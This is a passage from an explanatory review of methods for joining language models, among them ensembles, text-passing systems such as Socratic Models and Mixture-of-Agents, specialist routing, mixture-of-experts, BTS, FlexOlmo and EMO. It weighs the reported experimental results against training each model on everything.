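None of these experiments measured the gain from joining two language models as the overlap in their training text increased step by step, with everything else fixed. Fixing everything else is impossible, because if each model trains on *n* tokens and a share *s* of them is common to both, the pair has seen *n*(2 − *s*) different tokens. An experimenter who reduces the overlap must therefore either give the pair more text in total or train each model on less.

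### Why can the most useful partners be hard to join?

*Branch-Train-Merge* also measures the tradeoff between making models easy to join and leaving each with something to add, by varying how much of the training took place before the copies separated. Without any shared training, averaging the models' weights produced perplexities in the thousands, even though the models had started from the same random weights. Averaging worked best when about 60 to 70 per cent of the compute went into shared training. Blending output probabilities was much less sensitive to this share and worked well anywhere from 20 to 80 per cent.

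However, shared training also leaves models with less to add to each other. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that the longer models train together before separating, the less their predictions differ afterwards, and that this difference shrinks in a regular mathematical pattern. At the extreme, two copies that never separate can be averaged perfectly, but combining them gains nothing because they are identical.

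Connectors have a milder version of the problem. They can link networks with different weights, but GPT-J's better results with CLIP than with BEIT suggest that they too work best when the networks have something in common. Pari and colleagues' idea of compatible specialisation, discussed under weight merging, describes models that are not too alike but can still use each other's internal states.

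Models that exchange text can differ more than models joined through their internal states or weights, because they need only a common language. The tension between keeping specialists compatible and letting them differ is therefore strongest for weight averaging and weakest for text. For methods that use internal states or weights, a sensible compromise is to give the specialists the same general training and then train each on separate data from its own subject.

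### What gains survive overlap?

Models trained on identical data can still differ. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared models with the same design and training data but different random seeds, which set choices such as the starting weights. The models still made different predictions, and averaging those predictions lowered the loss. They differed more on specialised text such as chess games, chemical notation and formal mathematical proofs.

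Across several families of public models, most of which differed only in their random seeds, models with ten times as many parameters disagreed 24 to 37 per cent less. The avoidable loss that remained after averaging fell more, by 42 to 53 per cent. Averaging therefore removed a larger share of the avoidable loss in larger models, although that share depends on an uncertain estimate of the loss that no model could avoid.

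This result is encouraging for joining models, but it seems to conflict with the finding by Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues that better models make more similar mistakes. However, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured token probabilities on ordinary web text, while the other two studies examined answers to exam questions, some from models fine-tuned to follow instructions. Goel and colleagues found a stronger trend among the fine-tuned models, so fine-tuning may make models more alike.

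Disagreement between models trained from different random seeds can help cancel random errors, but it cannot supply a fact that was missing from the training text. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) adds that even where equally accurate models with different errors are possible, ordinary training often fails to produce them unless the developer aims for diversity.

Private or rare data can give one model knowledge that another lacks, even when most of their training data overlaps. Two models might share 99 per cent of their training text, but if the remaining 1 per cent of one model's text is a company's internal records, only that model can answer questions about them. The overall overlap is then a poor guide to how much the models differ on the tasks the company wants them for.

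Two models can also fail on the same problems separately and still solve them when joined. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment with invented keys, both models failed on more than 99 per cent of the arithmetic problems, yet the joined system solved most of them. Measuring shared failures therefore cannot distinguish tasks that need both models from tasks that are too hard even for the joined system.

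Overlapping knowledge can still make tasks that need both models rarer. Suppose two models share 1,000 facts, and each also knows 50 private facts that the other doesn't. The second model adds 50 facts to the first one's 1,050. Of the roughly 604,000 possible pairs of facts, 50 × 50 = 2,500 combine a private fact from each model, so questions about those pairs need both models. If each model had only 25 private facts, the second would add half as many facts, but the number of questions that need both would fall by three-quarters, to 625.

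If people combined facts at random, overlap would reduce the opportunities for joint capability faster than it reduced the gain in coverage, but people usually want a particular combination. A hospital with one model trained on its own treatment records and another trained on drug research may have many questions that need both, even if the two models share nearly all their other training data.

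## Do different models working together in text solve what none solves alone?

A hospital with one model trained on its treatment records and another trained on drug research could join them by giving each model the other's written answers. Joining models through text takes the least work to set up, but Feng and colleagues rank it as the level that needs the most computation to run, out of four, because several models have to write out text for every question.

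In some of these systems, every model answers the same question, and a vote or another model picks the final answer. In others, each model does a different part of the task. Picking among finished answers can let a system solve more problems than any one of its models, but each solution still comes from a single model. A search for problems that the models can only solve together should therefore start with the systems that divide the work.

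### Captioning a picture in three steps

In *Socratic Models*, Zeng, Attarian and colleagues (2022) captioned pictures without any new training by passing text between CLIP and GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that accepted only text. CLIP first compares the picture with ready-made lists of places, objects, types of image and numbers of people. A program puts the best matches into a template to produce a description, for example that the photo was probably taken at a market and might contain bananas. GPT-3 then continues this text with 20 different captions. CLIP scores the captions against the picture, and the program returns the one with the highest score.

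As in the systems with trained connectors, neither model can caption a picture alone. But Zeng and colleagues had already divided the task into steps when they wrote the template.

On 100 photographs, the chain scored 44.5 for overlap with captions written by people, while ZeroCap, an earlier method that also needed no training on captions, scored 18.0. ClipCap, which joins CLIP to the older GPT-2 and was fine-tuned on the dataset's own captions, scored 152.4. Some of this gap was due to style, because putting three sample captions in GPT-3's prompt raised the chain's score to 76.3. The rest could be due to ClipCap's training or the detail that the chain loses between CLIP and GPT-3.

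### What is lost when a state becomes words?

Zeng and colleagues say their system often missed the colour of a shirt, the expression on a face and the relative positions of objects. The lists had no entries for such details, so GPT-3 could only guess them. The final step, a choice among 20 captions, restores at most log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits of information from the picture, about as much as four yes-or-no answers.

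Any written message has a similar limit. One token from a vocabulary of 128,000 conveys at most log₂ 128,000 ≈ 17 bits, while an internal state of 4,096 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, takes 65,536 bits. These figures overstate the loss, because much of the state may be redundant or useless to the other model, and a model can write more than one token. Writing also hides the first model's uncertainty, because the next model receives only the words the software picked.

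How much information is lost in text depends on the task, since a short name passes through intact but a face is hard to describe in any number of words. In another experiment by Zeng and colleagues, a system captioned pictures in articles using the article's text and a list of objects from CLIP, and scored 38.9. When GPT-3 also received a person's description of the picture, the score rose to 93.8. CLIP's short list had evidently left out a lot that GPT-3 could have used. However, GPT-3 did about as well as the combined system when given only the article, so the 38.9 is poor evidence that joining the two models helped.

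Combining models had a clearer benefit in matching videos to their captions. CLIP alone ranked the right caption first for 40.3 per cent of the videos. Zeng and colleagues added a speech recogniser, had GPT-3 summarise what people said, and used another language model to score how similar the summary was to each caption. They then multiplied this score by CLIP's. Accuracy rose to 44.7 per cent. The whole gain came from the 1,007 of 2,990 videos that had enough speech to use, where accuracy rose from 41.5 to 54.9 per cent. Speech supplied information that CLIP could not get from the pictures, and a short summary was enough to pass it on.

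### Can a system find the right answer among several?

When several models answer the same question, the hard part is knowing which one to believe. *How (not) to ensemble LVLMs for VQA* (Alazraki, Castrejon and colleagues, 2023) studied this with questions about pictures that require encyclopaedic knowledge. The study made nine systems by giving three models, PaLI, PaLM and GPT-3, three kinds of input each: the question alone, the question with a caption of the picture, and the question with a Wikipedia passage found through Google Lens, an image search tool.

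| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Majority vote among the nine | 45.3% |
| Best of the nine (PaLM with Lens) | 48.8% |
| PaLM with Lens, or with a caption if Lens finds nothing | 52.4% |
| Larger evaluator model with Lens, answering alone | 52.7% |
| Best combination, checked by the evaluator | 53.4% |
| Perfect choice among the nine | 67.0% |

Voting did worse than the best system because a right answer that only one system gives loses to a wrong answer that several give. Relying on the models' confidence worked little better. In a test of 1,000 questions with the three Lens systems, choosing the answer with the highest probability scored 49.2 per cent, slightly below PaLM's 49.4. A trained classifier that weighed the three probabilities scored 50.6, while choosing perfectly every time would have scored 57.5.

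Alazraki and colleagues also had the models rate their confidence in their answers. In a small trial, 56 per cent of the answers PaLM rated "very confident" were right, compared with 67 per cent of those it rated "confident". The ratings also depended heavily on how the question was worded. PaLI gave a confident rating to about 65 per cent of its answers with one wording and 17 per cent with another.

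The best combination used a larger version of PaLM as an outside evaluator. The evaluator never scored above 43 per cent when it simply saw all the answers and picked one. It did better when it checked each system's steps, such as whether Lens had found a bird when the question was about a bird. The combined system went through the nine systems' answers in a fixed order, leaving out those based on the plain question, and stopped at the first one that passed this check.

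This recovered 4.6 of the 18.2 points between the best system and a perfect choice, or about a quarter. But the evaluator was only 0.7 points worse when it answered the questions itself. PaLM alone also achieved most of the gain by using a caption whenever Lens found nothing. So nearly all of the improvement came from a larger model or a better choice of input rather than from having different models.

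### Splitting a question among specialists

*Experts are all you need* (Sridharan, Roy and colleagues, 2025) describes Comp-LLM, a system in which a fine-tuned model splits a question into smaller ones and identifies which of them depend on the answers to others. A router averages a model's internal states for each smaller question and compares the result with a similar average for each specialist's training data. It sends the question to the closest specialist, or to a general model if none is close enough. The system adds each answer to the prompts of any later questions that depend on it, and another model writes the final reply.

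The specialists were copies of Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned on chemistry, biology or mathematics. To test them on questions that require knowledge of several subjects, Sridharan and colleagues had GPT-4o replace a term in a question with a description of it from another field. For example, a biology question about how blood carries oxygen might instead ask how blood carries the element with atomic number 8. A chemistry specialist could identify the element, and a biology specialist could then answer the question. The scores below measure word overlap with the reference answers, and a perfect score is 1.

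| System | Two specialists | Three specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, whole question | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Fine-tuned Llama 2 34B, whole question | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Llama 2 70B, not fine-tuned, whole question | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Split question, specialists chosen at random | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Comp-LLM | 0.78 | 0.76 |

With two specialists, Comp-LLM has about 35 billion parameters, including those in the splitter, the general model and the model that writes the reply. It beat the fine-tuned single model of nearly the same size and came close to the one twice as large. Splitting the question might explain much of this result. When Comp-LLM split the question but chose between the two specialists at random, it scored 0.71, compared with 0.54 for a fine-tuned 7B model that received the question whole. Choosing the right specialist added another 0.07. With three specialists, the random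 choice was wrong more often, and choosing correctly added 0.20.

The random system also shows that using the wrong specialist hurts performance, a problem that a single model fine-tuned on all the subjects would avoid. Sridharan and colleagues trained such models but tested them only on whole questions. If one of them matched Comp-LLM when given the same small questions, the separate specialists would have added nothing.

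The test also suits the system unusually well, because GPT-4o both combined the questions and wrote many of the examples used to train the splitter to separate them. With OPT, an older family of models, Comp-LLM lost its advantage in the tests with three specialists. A fine-tuned model with 13 billion parameters matched it on dependent questions and did slightly better on independent ones, though Comp-LLM had only 4 billion parameters.

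A system made of several models can be slow to run. On one graphics processor, the Llama version of Comp-LLM took 109 seconds per question, while a 13-billion-parameter model took under 5. A 70-billion-parameter model took 892 seconds, but only because it did not fit in the processor's memory.

### Several models, or several attempts by one?

Combining whole answers can do more than choose the best one, because a model that receives six answers may write a seventh that is better than any of them. In *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), six openly available models each answered every question. Each model then received all six answers and wrote a new one, and a final model combined the six new answers into a single reply, for a total of 13 written answers per question.

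On AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 everyday instructions, the system scored 65.1 per cent, compared with 57.5 for GPT-4o and 51.3 for the best of the six models. The scores estimate how often a judge based on GPT-4 would pick an answer over GPT-4's, after adjusting for length. Wang and colleagues found that the system did much better when the final model wrote a new reply than when it selected one of the answers it received, so the system was doing more than routing.

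They also tested whether the models had to be different, using a shorter version with one round of answers. Passing a single answer to the final model gave a score of 47.8 per cent. Six answers from one model, apparently Qwen1.5-110B, gave 56.7, and one answer from each of six models gave 61.3. Variety therefore seems to help compared with repeating Qwen1.5-110B, which was not the strongest of the six. But when Wang and colleagues took all six answers from WizardLM, the strongest, the score was 63.8, higher than the mixture's.

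In *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) mainly compare a mixture of models with repeated attempts by one model, which they call Self-MoA. With six answers and the same final model in each case, Self-MoA using WizardLM scored 65.7 per cent and the mixture scored 59.1. Alone, WizardLM scored 53.1 and the six models averaged 37.3, so the mixture replaced five of WizardLM's answers with answers from weaker models. The comparison equalises the number of answers but not the exact amount of computation, because the models differ in size and in how much they write. It also slightly favours Self-MoA, because Li and colleagues already knew which model did best on this test.

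A second experiment is closer to the question of joining specialists. Li and colleagues tried 13 mixtures of six answers from a general model, a code model and a mathematics model, and had the general model combine the answers.

| Accuracy | General knowledge | Predicting what code does | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best specialist, one answer | 66.2% | 49.5% | 69.6% |
| Best mixture for that test | 68.9% | 47.0% | 67.6% |
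| Six answers from the best specialist | 69.0% | 50.8% | 68.4% |

On code and mathematics, even the best mixture did worse than a single answer from the specialist. In mathematics, combining six answers from the specialist also did worse than using one, so the general model that wrote the final answer must have got some problems wrong that the specialist had answered correctly. When the mathematics model combined its own answers, it scored 69.8 per cent, hardly better than answering once.

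Mixtures should be most useful when nobody knows in advance which subject a question belongs to. To test this, Li and colleagues treated the three tests as one. The best mixture averaged 60.0 per cent, compared with 59.7 for six attempts by the code model, which had the best average of any single model. But sending each test to its specialist would have averaged 61.7, with one answer per question instead of the mixture's six.

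Diversity did help when the quality of the answers stayed the same. Li and colleagues measured both across more than 70 mixtures and fitted

*t* = *αq* + *βd* + *γ*

where *t* is the system's accuracy, *q* the average accuracy of the models that supply answers, and *d* the variety of their answers. They put *q* and *d* on a common scale, so that *α* and *β* are comparable. For general knowledge, *α* was 2.6 and *β* was 1.8, and for code they were 4.5 and 1.4. Quality therefore mattered more than variety.

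It is hard to tell whether a gain from mixing models comes from their variety. After combining 30 answers from Qwen2-7B on the general knowledge test, Li and colleagues added answers from Llama 3.1 8B, and accuracy rose by about 2 per cent. The two models are almost equally accurate alone, which suggests that variety helped. But in another comparison, six answers from Llama scored 71.3 per cent, three from each model scored 70.7, and six from Qwen scored 69.0, so Llama's answers may just be easier to combine.

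Li and colleagues' results cast serious doubt on the claim that different models make each other more accurate. They provide less evidence about whether models can do together what none can do alone, because none of these tests consists of tasks that need one step from each specialist.

### Different ways of working on one puzzle

Copies of one model can also form a varied group if they approach a problem differently. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes Johan Land's system for ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which a solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. The system makes some attempts by reasoning in words, some by writing programs, some by working visually and some by deliberating for longer. A judge then compares the full reasoning behind each attempt.

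This design addresses the difficulty that Alazraki and colleagues ran into. Several rules can fit the same examples, so a judge that receives only the final grids has little basis for choosing between them, and a vote can favour a rule only because it is the most obvious. A judge that reads the full reasoning may notice that one attempt relied on a coincidence. A high score would therefore not by itself show that different models complement one another. Running one model in all four ways, with the same judge and budget, would separate the benefit of several models from the benefit of several methods.

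### How strong is the case for collaboration?

Feng and colleagues argue more broadly that one model always underrepresents some data, skills and people. Training it further to fill these gaps may damage its other abilities, and some data should not leave its owner. Groups that big companies neglect could instead contribute their own models. By October 2025, Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, hosted more than two million.

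Their evidence about skills is that different models led different rankings in November 2024, with Gemini first on one, GPT-4o on another and a version of InternLM on a third. This supports choosing a model to suit the task, which widens coverage, but it doesn't show that the three would achieve more by working together. They also suggest that separate models can catch each other's mistakes, while a model that reviews its own work tends to confirm it. This is plausible and consistent with PaLM's poor judgement of its own answers. Yet in Alazraki and colleagues' experiment, using a larger model to check the others was barely better than letting the larger model answer.

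Feng and colleagues say that researchers have no agreed way to evaluate joined systems and mostly use tests designed for one model. They also report that industry makes little use of these methods. They suggest this is partly because many methods need extra parts, such as routers, while developers usually share only the models' weights.

The argument from private data is the most convincing, because only one model has the data. The hospital could keep its own model on its own computers and send only written answers to a general model elsewhere. The data could still leak, since a model can reveal what it was trained on, as Feng and colleagues acknowledge. The hospital could instead search its records for relevant passages and put those in the general model's prompt. Feng and colleagues object that language models don't always make full use of text they are given, but the same objection applies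 to a second model's answer, which is also text in a prompt. The specialist would have to provide something that a search could not, such as a pattern across thousands of patients that no single record shows.

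## Why do developers still train one model on everything?

Most large developers hold all their data in one place and usually train a single model on all of it, whereas a hospital that can't share its records has a good reason to train its own. The developers' data includes program code even when the model isn't meant for programming. In *To Code, or Not To Code*, Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025) note that code made up 4.5 per cent of the training data for Meta's Llama 2 and 17 per cent for Llama 3. One possible reason for including it is that learning to predict code may improve a model's other skills. If so, dividing code and text between two specialists weakens at least one of them before anyone joins them.

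### Does code improve anything besides programming?

Aryabumi and colleagues trained 64 models, with either 470 million or 2.8 billion parameters. In one comparison, they trained each of the smaller models on 400 billion tokens. One model received only text. Another received equal amounts of code and text for the first half of its training, then a mix of one-tenth code and nine-tenths text. On tests of reasoning in ordinary language, it scored 8.2 per cent higher than the text-only model, so if the text-only model had scored 50, it would have scored 54.1. A third model, which spent the first half of its training on code alone, scored 8.8 per cent higher than the text-only model.

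The results for factual knowledge are less clear. The second model beat the text-only model by 4.1 per cent, but the published figures for its lead over the third model conflict. One is 21 per cent, while two other figures imply only about 4 per cent.

Aryabumi and colleagues also varied the share of code in the training data, giving each model 200 billion tokens. The model trained on a quarter code was best at reasoning. It scored 3.4 per cent higher than the text-only model, despite being trained on 50 billion fewer tokens of text, but was 3.4 per cent worse on factual knowledge. The code-only model was 18.3 per cent worse than the text-only model at reasoning and 86 per cent worse at factual questions. The text-only model solved none of the programming problems.

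Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, dispute the idea that code itself improves reasoning. They assembled about 10 trillion tokens of training data and separated standalone programs, with their comments removed, from documents that mix code with explanations, such as notebooks and question-and-answer pages. They trained models with and without the standalone programs, keeping the mixed documents in both cases. The model trained with the standalone programs was much better at programming but 14 per cent worse at mathematics on average. It did 47 per cent worse on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, but about as well as the other model on school mathematics.

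Zhao and colleagues kept the total number of training tokens fixed, so the model trained without programs received more of everything else, including mathematics. If programs had been a fifth of the mixture, removing them would have increased every other part by a quarter. The experiment shows that standalone programs were less useful for mathematics than the data that replaced them, but it doesn't show that reading programs damages a model's mathematics.

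The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Aryabumi and colleagues counted some web pages and other marked-up documents as code, and these contain a lot of ordinary language. In one experiment, they replaced 15 per cent of a code-only model's data with notebooks, discussions of code and programming questions. Reasoning improved by 6.3 per cent, while programming got 9.4 per cent worse. This fits Zhao and colleagues' preferred explanation that models benefit from documents that set out reasoning in explicit steps.

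Zhao and colleagues tested that explanation by training a small classifier to recognise the layout of code and using it to pick out mathematical text with a similar layout. When these passages replaced some of the other mathematical text, average mathematics scores rose by 17.6 per cent and programming scores fell by only about 1 per cent. The selected passages were also much longer and had more steps than ordinary mathematics examples, so layout may not be the only cause.

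*On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (Waheed, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion by fine-tuning models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on altered versions of the same programs. Disrupting a program's structure did more harm than disrupting its meaning, for instance with misleading comments. Pseudocode and flowcharts could work as well as real code. The benefit also depends on the task. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) compared training mixtures with 25, 35 and 45 per cent code, and found that models trained on more code did better on science questions and worse on physical reasoning. It warns that such patterns in small models may not hold in larger ones.

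### What would a text-only specialist lack?

If the benefit comes largely from mixed documents, they are a problem for anyone separating the specialists' data. A notebook that explains a calculation and then programs it has to go to the text specialist, the code specialist or both. If the text specialist gets it, that model is no longer trained on text alone, but withholding it removes the material that seems most useful for reasoning.

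A connector can't undo this loss by itself, because it leaves the text specialist's layers unchanged. In the example with scores of 50 and 54.1, joining a code model to the text-only model would have to add 4.1 points to match the model trained on both text and code. It might do so by letting the text model use the code model's internal states. We can't tell from Bansal and colleagues' experiment, because both of their models could already write programs before they were joined.

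Developers can avoid most of the problem by first training a general model on everything and then making specialists from copies of it. Each copy starts with whatever the general model gained from mixing subjects, although further training may erode it. The most successful attempts to train a model in separate parts work this way.

### The experts in a mixture-of-experts model

Many current models contain experts, as some of Shukor and colleagues' native models did, but these are not separately trained specialists. In an ordinary transformer, each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token's state. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the feed-forward block with many smaller ones, the experts. A small router inside the layer scores them for each token, and the layer computes

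*y* = Σ *gᵢEᵢ*(*x*), summed over the *k* experts with the highest scores

where *x* is the token's state, *Eᵢ* an expert and *gᵢ* its weight. Because only *k* experts run, a model can have many more parameters than it uses for any one token. The training program adjusts the router and all the experts together, on the same mixture of data, and usually adds a penalty that spreads the tokens evenly among the experts.

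The experts end up dividing the work mostly by narrow task rather than by school subject. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) used a language model to label hundreds of experts by the text on which they had the most effect, and found jobs such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a language for typesetting formulas. A medical question may therefore need experts from all over the model, and nobody can take out a medical expert and use it alone.

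### Specialists from copies of one model

*Branch-Train-Merge* trained eight copies of one model separately as specialists and combined them only by blending their next-token probabilities. A larger version covered 64 subjects and had 22.4 billion parameters in total. The paper reports that this larger system predicted text as well as a single model trained with 2.5 times as much compute. This is a large saving, but prediction error doesn't measure whether the specialists can solve a problem together.

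*Branch-Train-MiX* (2024) starts the same way but ends with one model. It turns the copies' feed-forward blocks into the experts of a mixture-of-experts model, averages the remaining weights and then trains the whole model. The compute-heavy middle stage, in which the copies are trained separately, needs no communication between them. The last stage lets the parts adapt to each other, but it requires someone to have data from every subject.

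Zhang, Bhargava and colleagues (2025), in *BTS* (short for Branch-Train-Stitch), kept the specialists frozen instead. They began with a general model of 2.7 billion parameters and trained three copies on 200 billion tokens each, one on code, one on mathematics and one on many languages. They then connected the specialists to the original model at four depths. At two of these, the original model's state *h*₀ takes in the specialists' states *hᵢ*:

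*h*₀ ← *g*₀*h*₀ + Σ *gᵢPᵢhᵢ*

At the other two, information flows the other way:

*hᵢ* ← (1 − *gᵢ*)*hᵢ* + *gᵢPᵢh*₀

*P* is a trained matrix that translates the states, and the weights *g* change from token to token. Training these connections took 15 billion tokens and changed 264 million parameters.

The joined system averaged 28.1 on eight tests, while the best specialists averaged 25.4 and blending the models' probabilities gave 26.9. But it beat every component on only two tests, by 0.2 and 0.5 points. Zhang and colleagues' main comparison also doesn't include a single model trained on all 600 billion tokens the specialists used, so it doesn't show whether separate training was a good use of compute. The joined system uses 11 billion parameters for every token, about four times as many as one specialist.

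They also tested whether a mathematics specialist and a Russian specialist could together solve mathematics problems in Russian.

| System | Russian problems solved |
|---|---|
| Original general model | 12.8% |
| Mathematics specialist | 10.8% |
| Russian specialist | 9.6% |
| General model, trained further on Russian mathematics | 14.0% |
| BTS, with connections in both directions | 16.0% |
| BTS, with the same kind of connection throughout | 11.6% |
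| Specialists turned into one mixture-of-experts model and trained together | 18.4% |

The joined system did better than both specialists, but its lead over the further-trained general model is two points, or five problems if the test has 250 questions, as the scores suggest. All the joined systems needed training on the combined task, with 2 billion tokens of Russian mathematics, to do well. Training everything together gave the best result. The fall to 11.6 per cent is useful evidence that two-way exchange can matter when a task needs both specialists, since the simpler connections worked just as well on tests of the separate subjects.

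### FlexOlmo

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a fair test against joint training. Its method is for organisations that want to contribute to one model without sharing their data. They all start from the same public model, which has 7 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens of web text. Each organisation places a copy of the public model's feed-forward blocks beside the originals and trains only that copy and its part of the router on 50 billion tokens of its own data.

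The frozen originals are meant to keep the copies compatible. Each new expert learns to work with the public one, so two experts trained separately should still work together. When Shi and colleagues trained the specialists in the ordinary way, then combined them, the average score was 38.8, compared with 46.7 for their method.

The router has to work without joint training too. Each organisation trains one vector *rᵢ*, which starts as an average of numerical descriptions of its documents. For a token with state *x*, its expert gets the score

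*rᵢ* · *x* + *bᵢ*

where *bᵢ* is a negative correction, needed because the new experts have competed with the public expert but never with each other. Stacking the organisations' vectors produces the complete router. An optional final step adjusts it on public text that resembles the private data.

Shi and colleagues compared a version of FlexOlmo with experts in public, mathematics, educational and code data to a mixture-of-experts model trained on all four datasets together. With the same training compute, FlexOlmo averaged 47.8 and the jointly trained model averaged 46.3. But joint training takes about twice as much compute per token, so it used only half the data. With all the data and twice the compute, the jointly trained model averaged 51.5 and beat FlexOlmo in every group of tests.

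Shi and colleagues call the second gap slight, but at 3.7 points it is more than twice FlexOlmo's lead in the first comparison. Separate training looks slightly better when compute is limited and data is plentiful. A developer who has all the data and the extra compute would do better to train one model on all of it.

In another experiment, Shi and colleagues added mathematics and code experts to a model trained on 4 trillion tokens. The resulting FlexOlmo model averaged 52.8, against 49.8 for OLMo 2, an ordinary model trained from the same starting point with equal compute. But FlexOlmo takes 2.5 times as much computation to run, so some of the three-point gain may come from its larger size.

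### Do joined models exceed their specialists?

Developers who train specialists before building a final model want to know whether that model improves on the specialists or only keeps their abilities. The table compares each joined system with its best single component overall and with the best component on each test.

| Average score | Best single component | Best component for each test | Joined system |
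|---|---|---|---|
| BTS, three specialists | 25.4 | 28.8 | 28.1 |
| FlexOlmo, four datasets | 42.5 | 46.4 | 47.8 |
| FlexOlmo, eight datasets | 42.4 | 51.8 | 52.4 |

BTS preserves most of its specialists' skills in one system. FlexOlmo improves on its specialists slightly, but unevenly. The version with eight datasets beat every component on broad tests of knowledge and reasoning, but it was worse than the relevant specialist at mathematics (48.5 against 53.1), poetry (62.2 against 67.5) and code (17.2 against 21.0). Broad tests cover many subjects, so much of the gain could come from using a different expert for each question. None of these averages shows that the system solved problems that needed two specialists at once.

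Distillation offers another way to turn specialists into one model. The developer trains several copies of a general model, each on one subject, and has them answer questions in that subject. One final model then trains on all the answers. Unlike FlexOlmo, this model costs no more to run than a single specialist of the same size. If specialist *d* gives the next token the probabilities *p_d* and the final model gives *q*, training can minimise

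*L* = Σ KL(*p_d* ‖ *q*), summed over the specialists, each on its own subject

The sum is zero when the final model exactly reproduces each specialist in that specialist's subject. So this kind of training is meant to preserve the specialists' skills, and no term rewards going beyond them. The final model may still exceed them if learning from one specialist helps it in another's subject, or if the developer later rewards it directly for correct answers. The larger models in Goel and colleagues' experiment improved by training on smaller models' answers, so a teacher's ability isn't a strict limit.

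### Can joint training produce separable parts?

*EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) trains a mixture-of-experts model on everything at once, but in a way that produces groups of experts for different subjects. The model has 14 billion parameters and uses 1 billion for each token. For each document, the router averages its scores over all the tokens to pick a pool of experts, and each token's experts must come from that pool. Because a document usually stays on one subject, experts that are often used together come to share subjects, without anyone having to label the documents as medicine or politics.

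The complete EMO model performs almost as well as an ordinary mixture-of-experts model trained on the same trillion tokens. It scored about one point lower on average and lower on four of five groups of tests, although Wang and colleagues say it matches the ordinary model. EMO's advantage is that it loses less performance when someone keeps only the experts most useful for one subject. With a quarter of the experts, EMO lost about 1 point, while the ordinary model lost about 10. With an eighth, the losses were about 3 and 15 points.

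EMO therefore offers a smaller model for each subject, one of the main attractions of specialists, without giving up much of the benefit of joint training. Wang and colleagues also took out 32 of its 128 experts, fine-tuned them and put them back. The complete model improved, though by less than the 32 experts had improved on their own. This early test suggests that developers could compromise by training everything together first and updating parts of the model separately later.

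### Reasons to join models without a new capability

Separate training can be worthwhile even if the joined model never does anything its parts could not. In ordinary large-scale training, thousands of processors must constantly exchange updates, which requires fast connections. Specialists can train in different places and at different times, so a group of universities could build a model that none of them has the equipment to train alone. A company with one large data centre has less to gain, and it pays to run the joined model's extra parameters every time someone uses it.

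Being able to add a skill later is a stronger reason to train specialists separately. A model can forget a lot in further training. FlexOlmo's code specialist averaged 38.7 on nine general multiple-choice tests, while the public model scored 68.4. When Shi and colleagues instead added four new experts to the existing four, the mathematics score fell by about two points and the other scores they had measured before changed by less than one. These small changes are uncertain because the two rounds used different numbers of test questions. Each expert is also trained to work with one particular public model, so a developer who replaces that model loses the saving and has to train the experts again.

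Joint training may not be possible with private data, even if it would produce a better model. FlexOlmo improved greatly on its public model without requiring anyone to pool their data, although Shi and colleagues only simulated the private collections, using material such as news articles and Reddit posts. An organisation can also withdraw by removing its expert. When the researchers removed the news expert, news writing got worse and most other abilities hardly changed. There is no comparable way to remove what an ordinary model learned from one dataset.

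Sharing an expert can still reveal some of the data it was trained on. Shi and colleagues gave the models the openings of 10,000 documents from the mathematics collection and checked whether they could reproduce the rest. The mathematics specialist reproduced 1.6 per cent of the documents almost exactly, and FlexOlmo 0.7 per cent. The public model, which had not trained on the collection, reproduced 0.1 per cent, probably because some openings have only one natural continuation. A rate of 0.7 per cent may be acceptable for textbooks, but in a collection of 10,000 patient records it would expose the records of about 70 patients. For sensitive data, Shi and colleagues recommend differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any one record can affect the weights. It usually reduces accuracy somewhat, and the hospital would have to weigh that loss against what its expert adds to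 the shared model.
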